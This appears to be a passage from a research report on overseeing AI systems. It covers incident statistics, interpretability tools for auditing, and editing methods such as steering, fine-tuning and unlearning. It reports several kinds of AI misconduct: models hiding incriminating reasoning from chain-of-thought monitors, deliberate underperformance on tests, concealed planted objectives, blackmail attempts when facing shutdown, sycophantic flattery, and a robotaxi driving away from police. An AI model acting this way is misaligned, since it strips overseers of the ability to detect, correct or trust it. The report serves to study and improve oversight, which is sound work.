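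Partial stops work best when an agent acts through services with identifiable owners, who can each refuse its requests. They are much weaker against someone who runs downloaded weights on their own hardware. That person controls the session, the credentials, the model and the chips, so outsiders can only cut off the agent's network access or electricity, or rely on the defenses of the systems it targets.

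### How often harmful systems are stopped

The best available figures come from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Of the 1,480 incidents recorded up to May 2026, Perez used 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400 from the same news reports. They classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

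Perez set these questions and the rules for answering them before the models began. After both models had finished and he had looked at a preview of 200 incidents, he registered his procedure for settling disagreements, then applied it to the full set. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
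| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| An infrastructure provider, such as a platform or cloud company | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

The technical cutoff, which is closest to the popular idea of a "kill switch", was the rarest of the five kinds of stop. Stops decided on by people and institutions were far more common. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

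It is not always clear what counts as a stop, and a somewhat different reading of the rule would change the totals. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete. But he does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

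The 80% also comes from a database that contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, so it is not an estimate of how often harmful AI systems keep running in general. A system that its operator quietly switched off in time is less likely to appear in the database. Deepfakes and other public harms are more likely to be reported than failures inside a company.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

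Perez did not classify a stop as impossible in any of the 1,213 incidents. Of the 972 without a stop, he judged that a way to stop the system was available but unused in 340, and possible but not in place in 632. In 506 of those 632, the technical means existed, but no one had the legal or institutional authority to use them or to make someone else do so. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology first. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts kept using it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew.

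An incident can count as a legal gap even if someone could have switched the system off. If an operator could have done so but had no duty to, a stop can reasonably be classified as either available or absent. The two models' classifications differed on this point for 273 of the 972 incidents. When none of his other rules applied, Perez classified such cases as available but unused, which lowers the number of legal gaps.

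Another rule raises the legal share. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps, because he judged that the main things missing were a duty to remove it and a remedy that works across borders. One could equally call the gap technical, since he also accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen out such content in advance. The rule settled 78 disagreements between the models. If those cases were counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to 68%.

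But the models also applied the rule themselves, and it appears among both models' reasons in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps, the legal share would be only about 41%. That is an extreme assumption, because some of those cases might count as legal for other reasons. Still, the finding that most gaps are legal depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes.

The classifications are also uncertain. The models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.47), on what stopped the system in 80% (0.46) and on whether a stop was feasible in 60% (0.32). Kappa corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. It tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were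 difficult, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the division into legal and technical gaps.

Perez classified 120 incidents as involving agentic systems, which act with little supervision. Of these, 32% ended in a stop, compared with 18% of incidents involving other systems. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technical. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over.

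Perez cautions that the models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, six involved software agents and one involved another kind of system. They are therefore mainly evidence about cars and robots that failed to detect a hazard in time. Six cases are too few to show what is usually missing when an agent sends emails or makes payments.

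## What can an overseer learn by inspecting a system's internals?

An overseer who wants to know why a system gave a particular answer can read its logs, the reasoning the model wrote before answering, or its activations. Logs are the easiest to get and understand, and activations are the hardest. Which source is most informative depends largely on what the overseer is trying to find out.

### Logs and tool calls

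To reconstruct a decision from the logs, an investigator finds the request and reads everything the model received, including the system prompt and any documents the software retrieved. They then compare this input with a reliable outside record and read the model's reply. If the model can use tools, the log should also list each tool call in order, with the values the model supplied and the result.

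In the housing-benefit example, this might take a few minutes. The log shows that the model received an income figure of 1,700, and the claimant's bank statements show that 600 of it was a repayment. The agency can correct the record without learning anything about the model's internals.

Logs are less helpful when the input was right. If the model itself had added the repayment to the income, the log would show that the model mishandled the figures, but not why.

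*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) examines what a deployer can see when another company hosts the model. The deployer can often secure logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls by contract, but it rarely gets the model's internal traces and usually has no access to activations. Lim simulated payment disputes under 20 access arrangements. Complete logs helped the deployer understand what had happened, while internal traces and control over the model's version helped it diagnose the cause. Because the disputes were simulated, the results mostly show what follows from Lim's assumptions, but they fit the housing example.

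### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the housing model had added the repayment to the income, its chain of thought might contain the line "total income: 1,100 + 600 = 1,700". An overseer would find the mistake much faster from that line than from the refusal alone. Developers also use automated monitors to read chains of thought in bulk and flag signs of misconduct.

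But the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false explanation can mislead an auditor. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields like colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to cite fields the rule didn't use, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

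True explanations raised the auditor's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%, while false ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%. These explanations were a few words long and came after the decision. A chain of thought may be more reliable because it comes before the answer and can influence it, but an auditor cannot assume that it is complete.

How much an overseer can learn from the chain of thought also varies between models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a technical report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the same report, as quoted by The Stack.

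OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra also sometimes escaped detection in tests that instructed it to do so. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, but Astra may leave less evidence when it does. An admission in Astra's reasoning would still help an investigator, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of good conduct than it was for Sol. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

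The chain of thought may become less useful in other companies' models too. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes data through the same layers several times so that the model can do more of its computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the design and extending it until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. Overseers would then have to rely more on activations.

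### Linear probes

The activations at one point in a model are a list of numbers, often thousands of them, with no labels. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from those numbers. To build one, a researcher runs many example texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, labels each text according to whether it has the property, and fits the probe to the labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula:

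*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are the probe's learned weights and offset, and *g* converts the result into a prediction, *ŷ*. For example, a hypothetical probe for "this text mentions a one-off payment" uses only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and an offset of −1. If the activations are 2 and 0.5, the result is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the usual choice of *g* converts into a probability of about 82%.

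An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses that information, because the probe is separate from the model (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The housing model receives each claimant's whole record, so a probe could probably recover the claimant's postcode from the activations even if only income affected the decision.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated the problem by showing that probes could predict a property considerably better than chance even when it was random noise, unrelated to the model's task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to detect.

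### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and is trained to rebuild each list of activations by adding together just a few of them. A researcher or another language model then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "monthly income" or "legal threats". For a new input, the autoencoder lists the active features and their strengths.

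These lists can draw attention to something unexpected. But each label is a guess based on examples, and it may not fit every text in which the feature is active. Like a successful probe, an active feature shows that something is present but not that it affected the answer.

### Causal tests

To find out whether a model uses some information, a researcher can change that information inside the model and observe the output. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a version that builds on probes:

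1. Run the input normally and record the output.
2. Run it again, but remove or alter the property in the activations at one layer.
3. Let the remaining layers compute an answer from the altered activations.
4. Compare the two outputs.

If removing the postcode from the housing model's activations turns a refusal into an approval, the model probably used the postcode. The researcher has to check that the change did not damage other information, such as income, because that could alter the answer too. The change lasts only for the test run, although developers can use similar techniques to alter how a model behaves in use.

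In this case, the agency can run a much simpler test by submitting the same claim with different postcodes and checking whether the decision changes. This requires only black-box access and shows whether the postcode made a difference, which is what a claimant is likely to care about. White-box access becomes necessary when someone wants to know where in the model the postcode has its effect, or when they cannot change the relevant factor in the input.

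### The search for a hidden objective

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can discover a problem without knowing in advance what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked four teams to investigate it. To create this objective, they trained the model to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, favour certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes or advice to drink bottled water. They also trained it to produce these quirks and conceal the reason from users.

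In an exercise comparing black-box with white-box access, four teams tried to identify the hidden objective of one model that had learned not to disclose it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. This is good evidence that people can find such an objective, but weak evidence about the value of white-box access, because the teams may have differed in skill and luck as well as in access.

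The exercise also included no harmless model that the teams could have wrongly accused. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Auditors received five models and had to identify which were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and activation probes, and two once they could also retrain the models. Random guessing would have done better on average. The probes were more informative than the transcripts but sometimes flagged harmless models, so a report that an audit "found signs" of misconduct means little without the audit's rate of false alarms.

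Auditors do better when a model does not try to conceal what it does. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly, and cleared both harmless models.

### Does white-box access help auditors?

Human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so newer studies mostly use AI agents as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a bias against AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

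The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for models with stronger training against confession.

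A sparse autoencoder did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. It showed features about government and regulation, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the number of successful runs rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. Two of the black-box tools reached 15 in 16. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed relevant features but the investigator could not interpret them. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap may narrow as investigators become more capable, so their results do not show that white-box evidence is worthless.

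In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the only white-box tools that reliably helped were those that use gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to the decision. The best of these, relevance patching, raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7% for models without explanations. Sparse autoencoders did not help, nor did the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words.

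The reason seems to be the same one that limits probes. Which field was being examined explained nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether that field was part of the decision rule explained only about 2% more. For relevance patching, the figures were about 3% and 56%. An auditor who wants to explain a decision therefore needs a tool that measures influence on the output, because a list of what the activations contain can be accurate and still point to the wrong field.

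There are two reasons to be careful with these comparisons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers plant such behaviours through narrow training, and that nobody knows whether a tool that finds them will also find problems that arise naturally. The training can also damage the test models. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models with a different method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its poor results may therefore be due to damaged test models rather than the tool itself.

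### Words that the model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, introduces a method for reading a model's activations called the Jacobian lens. It lists words that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later, even if the model never writes them.

To build the lens, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 varied texts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not one particular context. The result is a table of numbers, *J*. For any new activations *h*, the lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

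lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

Multiplying by *J* converts the activations into the form they would, on average, take in the final layer. The function norm rescales them, *U* is the model's table for turning final activations into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The researcher reads the words with the highest probabilities.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran causal tests. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the pattern for Soccer in the activations with the one for Rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

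The lens can reveal things that would be hard to learn from a log. In one test, an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it processed the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour had depended partly on treating the situation as a test.

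The researchers also applied the lens to the model from the hidden-objective exercise. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list even when someone asked the model an unrelated question, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. This is a promising way to screen models, but the researchers already knew which words to look for, unlike the human teams in the original exercise.

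The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The patterns it picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised bad behaviour might not involve these patterns at all. Worrying words in the lens's output are therefore a reason to investigate further, but their absence does not show that the model is safe.

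### Which questions need which access?

| Question | Useful evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model receive the right facts and instructions? | The input log and an outside record, such as a bank statement | The deployer's logs |
| What did the system do, and in what order? | The log of tool calls | The deployer's logs |
| Did the postcode affect the decision? | Repeated runs in which only the postcode changes | Black-box access to the same version of the model |
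| What steps did the model write down? | The chain of thought | The developer's records, unless it shares them |
| Do the activations contain the postcode? | A linear probe | White-box access |
| Where in the model does the postcode have its effect? | A causal test | White-box access, including the ability to change activations |
| Does the model have a harmful tendency that nobody has described? | Many varied prompts, with activation tools to suggest further questions | Black-box access to begin with, then white-box access |

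The input log is enough for the claimant whose record was wrong. Activations could at most confirm that the model treated the income as above the limit, which is already clear from its answer.

If the model received the repayment separately and added it anyway, the agency could resubmit the claim with the repayment relabelled as wages. An unchanged refusal would suggest that the model had ignored the label. The agency could then rewrite the model's instructions and test them on similar claims without white-box access. If that failed, activations would become useful, because the developer could use causal tests to find the layer at which the difference between a repayment and income stopped affecting the result.

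## What does editing a system change, and how predictable is the result?

Suppose the housing agency finds that its model adds one-off repayments to claimants' income. The agency can put a rule around the model or rewrite the system prompt, and the developer can also change the activations or the weights. The table lists edits roughly from shallowest to deepest and ends with a return to an earlier version. The costs and times are rough estimates and leave out testing, which often takes longer than the edit.

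| Edit | Cost | Speed | Scope | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or rule around the model | Ordinary programming | Minutes to days | Requests that match the rule | Remove the rule |
| System prompt | Someone's time to rewrite it | Minutes | Every request that uses the prompt | Restore the old text |
| Steering of activations | White-box access and example texts | Hours to prepare, seconds to switch on | Every request that runs with steering on | Switch it off |
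| Fine-tuning | From half an hour on one chip for a small model to a large computing bill | Minutes to weeks | Potentially everything the model does | Reload the old weights |
| Targeted weight edit | White-box access, little computing | Minutes per fact | One fact, plus some of its neighbours | Reload the old weights or subtract the change |
| Unlearning | Similar to fine-tuning | Hours to days | One body of knowledge, plus some general ability | Reload the old weights |
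| Return to an earlier version | Low, if someone kept a copy | Hours to a day | Everything that changed since, good and bad | Reinstall the newer version |

A rule added around the model is the easiest edit to predict. The agency could have ordinary software send every claim with a payment marked "repayment" to a caseworker, and it could work out in advance which claims the rule would catch. The rule would miss repayments with other labels, and it would not change how the model processes the remaining claims.

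A system prompt can express distinctions that are hard to program, such as the difference between one-off and regular payments. But only testing shows how the model will apply them. The prompt is also easy to change without permission, as happened with the chatbot Grok.

### Steering compared with prompting

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. At a chosen layer, software adds a fixed pattern to the activations:

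*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is a direction associated with some trait, and *α* sets the strength. A simple way to find *v* is to average the activations over texts that show the trait and subtract the average over texts that don't. If *h* is (2, 0.5), *v* is (−1, 0.2) and *α* is 1.5, the later layers receive (0.5, 0.8). Setting *α* to zero restores the original behaviour.

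Steering can have large effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. Adding this feature made the ordinary model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in models that had learned to give them. Too much steering makes a model incoherent, so the researchers limited the strength to keep incoherent answers to at most 10%.

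However, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that written instructions (prompting) still work better than steering overall. Steering matched or beat prompting for the coarsest traits but fell well behind when the target was more specific. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a partial explanation. A prompt strongly changes the activations at some words and barely affects others, and popular steering methods fail to reproduce this pattern. Their method, which estimates a separate steering strength for each word, outperformed other steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on two of the three benchmarks.

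The result also depends on which activations are used to build the steering vector *v*. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) changed only these activations and kept the steering procedure fixed, and the success rate changed substantially. The best vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce the desired behaviour. A request to ignore one-off repayments but not regular ones is fairly specific, so the agency has little reason to ask its developer for steering before trying an instruction.

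### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which adjusts its weights. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including recommendations of violence as a way to make quick money and arguments for wiping out humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

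The misalignment rate depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, and it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

The examples' implied purpose also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that most of the effect disappeared when the same flawed code came with an educational reason for writing it. Wang and colleagues produced a stronger effect outside programming, with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, while correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong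 advice, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice subtle errors in the training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models, comparing each model trained on flawed code with one trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the other 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more became misaligned in only one run, so a developer who tried the edit once could have concluded it was harmless.

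They also saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the task before it became misaligned. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its answers to other questions were still normal. Stopping at the last safe copy preserved 93% of the task learning on average, though only 75% in one case. This precaution takes little effort, but it works only if the developer tests how each copy behaves outside the task.

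Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This makes a quick repair weaker evidence that the misalignment has gone, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, which came from a different experiment.

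A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the subject used in training and checked separately whether the models had simply become less capable. Models with almost the same overall rate had very different problems. For a benefits agency, a rise in discrimination would matter much more than a rise in flattery.

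### Automated repair of known failures

The same sensitivity to training can help a developer fix a known problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and software scored the result on three to five public tests of the failure. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

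For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. When agents optimised for only one test, the result did not generalise, which suggests they had mostly taught the model to pass that test.

The agents' best methods also outscored ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

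Fixing one failure can make another worse. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures together and discarded any solution that significantly worsened one of them. After about 60 hours, some 2,400 training examples had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive for so little data, but the score covers only those ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiments are good evidence that developers can reduce a failure they can measure, but much weaker evidence about unmeasured side effects.

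### Changing one fact in the weights

Fine-tuning leaves it to the training process to decide which weights change. A targeted edit calculates the change directly. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat part of a middle layer as a lookup table, in which a "key" (the activations for a subject, such as the Space Needle) retrieves a "value" (what the model associates with it, such as Seattle). To insert a new fact, they replace the layer's weights *W* with:

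*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

- *k*∗ is the key for the subject, averaged over several short pieces of text that end in its name.
- *v*∗ is the new value. An optimisation process picks it to make the new fact likely while changing the model's general idea of the subject as little as possible.
- *Wk*∗ is the value that the layer returns now, so *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the gap that the edit has to close.
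- *C* records which keys tend to occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Its inverse, *C*⁻¹, shapes the change so that it disturbs other stored facts as little as possible.
- The denominator scales the change so that the new weights return exactly *v*∗ for the key *k*∗.

The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

An invented example shows why an edit may unintentionally change neighbouring facts too. Let *W* be (2, 1), so that the layer returns twice the first number in a key plus the second, and let *C* have no effect. The layer returns 2 for the subject's key, (1, 0), and the editor wants it to return 5. The formula changes *W* to (5, 1). The layer still returns 1 for an unrelated subject with the key (0, 1), but it now returns 3.8 instead of 2 for a similar subject with the key (0.6, 0.8).

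In tests on the model GPT-2 XL, the editing method ROME made the inserted false fact more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers reworded the question. The edit should not have changed facts about similar subjects, and for these the model preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the false fact every time, but the model then preferred the correct answer about similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

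Even a successful edit can have odd consequences. After Meng and colleagues edited the model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a research tool for editing one fact at a time, not as a practical way to maintain a model.

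Editing a real fact can also require changes to other facts that depend on it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of someone who changes teams. Other facts that depend on the team should change, but the person's nationality should not. Researchers usually check a list of related facts chosen beforehand, but *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) argues that such a list cannot reveal which other facts an update has corrupted. *KLOD* (2026) cites studies in which models forgot earlier edits or lost general ability as the number of edits grew.

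Later training can undo an edit as well. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a Llama 2 model with 1,000 facts edited using AlphaEdit, a newer method. Fine-tuning on unrelated material cut the edits' success rate from 93.23% to 50.45%. That was the largest drop in the study, and in a few cases the edits survived almost intact. A developer who corrects a fact this way has to retest it after every update.

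A targeted edit may be easier for an investigator to detect than fine-tuning, because it can leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how someone with access to the weights can use the rank-one pattern left by ROME, an editing method, to find the layer it changed.

### Does unlearned knowledge come back?

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, such as instructions for making weapons. A common method trains the model on two sets of text at once and minimises:

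loss = −(loss on text to forget) + *c* × (loss on text to retain)

The minus sign rewards the model for doing badly on the first set, and *c* controls how strongly the training protects everything else.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only makes it harder to access. They made a Llama 3 model unlearn five groups of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained it on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). Since the four groups give no clues about the fifth, most of the facts the model got right there must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

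After retraining, accuracy on facts from the model's original training returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same retraining. This held for every tested method that left other abilities largely intact. The questions were multiple choice, so a model that knew nothing would still have got some right. The share of knowledge recovered is therefore probably lower than 88%, though most of the knowledge seems to have survived.

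Knowledge can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn a set of news articles, then fine-tuned it on general instructions to repair its question answering. Its score for knowledge of the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1, while its score for repeating them word for word rose only from 12.3 to 14.3. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that the format of the new examples matters more than their topic. Harmless questions about other people brought the information back when they were worded like the forgotten questions, but questions about the original people in a different format did not.

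Someone who wants their personal details removed from a model therefore has reason to ask for a second test after the next update. Regulators have sometimes ordered the whole model deleted, which is more reliable but also removes everything else it could do.

### The sycophancy update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT whose main side effect the company discovered only after release. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

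OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as would be expected of a model that had learned to please users. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation results and the user trial, and released the update. It later said this decision was wrong.

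The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It was sensible to make the quick, shallow edit before the slow, thorough one, but the rollback could not undo any decisions users had made over the weekend on the model's advice.

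A more trivial case shows that a reward can affect behavior outside the setting where it was applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about these creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Yet during training, the mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the personality.

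OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the habit too. For its programming tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that hides the habit without removing it from the model's weights. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

### Correcting a decision and editing the system

The housing agency now drafts an instruction for the model to ignore one-off repayments, and tests it on 10,000 old claims. Of these, 300 contain a disputed payment. Caseworkers check all 300 and find that 240 are one-off repayments and 60 are regular payments with a similar label. The model counted all 300 as income under the old prompt and ignores them all under the new one.

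| Claims | Number | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a one-off repayment | 240 | Wrong | Right |
| With a regular payment that looks like a repayment | 60 | Right | Wrong |
| With no disputed payment | 9,700 | Same answer | Same answer |

The number of misread claims falls from 240 to 60, or from 2.4% to 0.6%, but the new mistakes affect different people. The system overstated the income of the first 240, and those this pushed over the limit of 1,500 lost a benefit they were entitled to. It now understates the income of the other 60, none of whom had complained, so the agency may overpay some of them and later demand the money back.

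The test should include the 9,700 undisputed claims because edits often have side effects where nobody expects them. If none of the answers to these claims change, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such changes is below 3 in 9,700, or about 0.03%. This holds only if future claims resemble the old ones.

The agency might do better with a rule that sends any claim with a possible repayment to a caseworker. If each one took 20 minutes, the 300 claims would take 100 hours, and careful caseworkers would get nearly all of them right. The agency could also use the new instruction and have caseworkers check only the claims whose outcome it changes.

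None of these edits gives the refused claimant their benefit. A caseworker still has to correct the income and approve the claim, which could happen the same day. Rerunning the claim with the new instruction would not help if the record gives only a total of 1,700, because the repayment would not be listed separately for the model to exclude.

Correcting one claim does not change the system for anyone else, and the claimant may face the same mistake when they renew their claim.

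The two remedies also require different evidence. A bank statement is enough to correct one claim, but a decision to edit the system should depend on how the edit affects thousands of other people, whose records only the agency has. An edit normally applies to future claims, so earlier refusals stand until someone reopens them. The agency's test has already identified the 240 claims with misread repayments, so the agency could review them without waiting for each claimant to complain.

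## Do human overseers use their powers well?

The plan to send the housing agency's doubtful claims to caseworkers assumed that caseworkers would decide nearly all of them correctly. Studies of people who review automated decisions suggest that this is optimistic. Reviewers often let wrong outputs through, and they also overturn correct ones.

### The conditions for effective oversight

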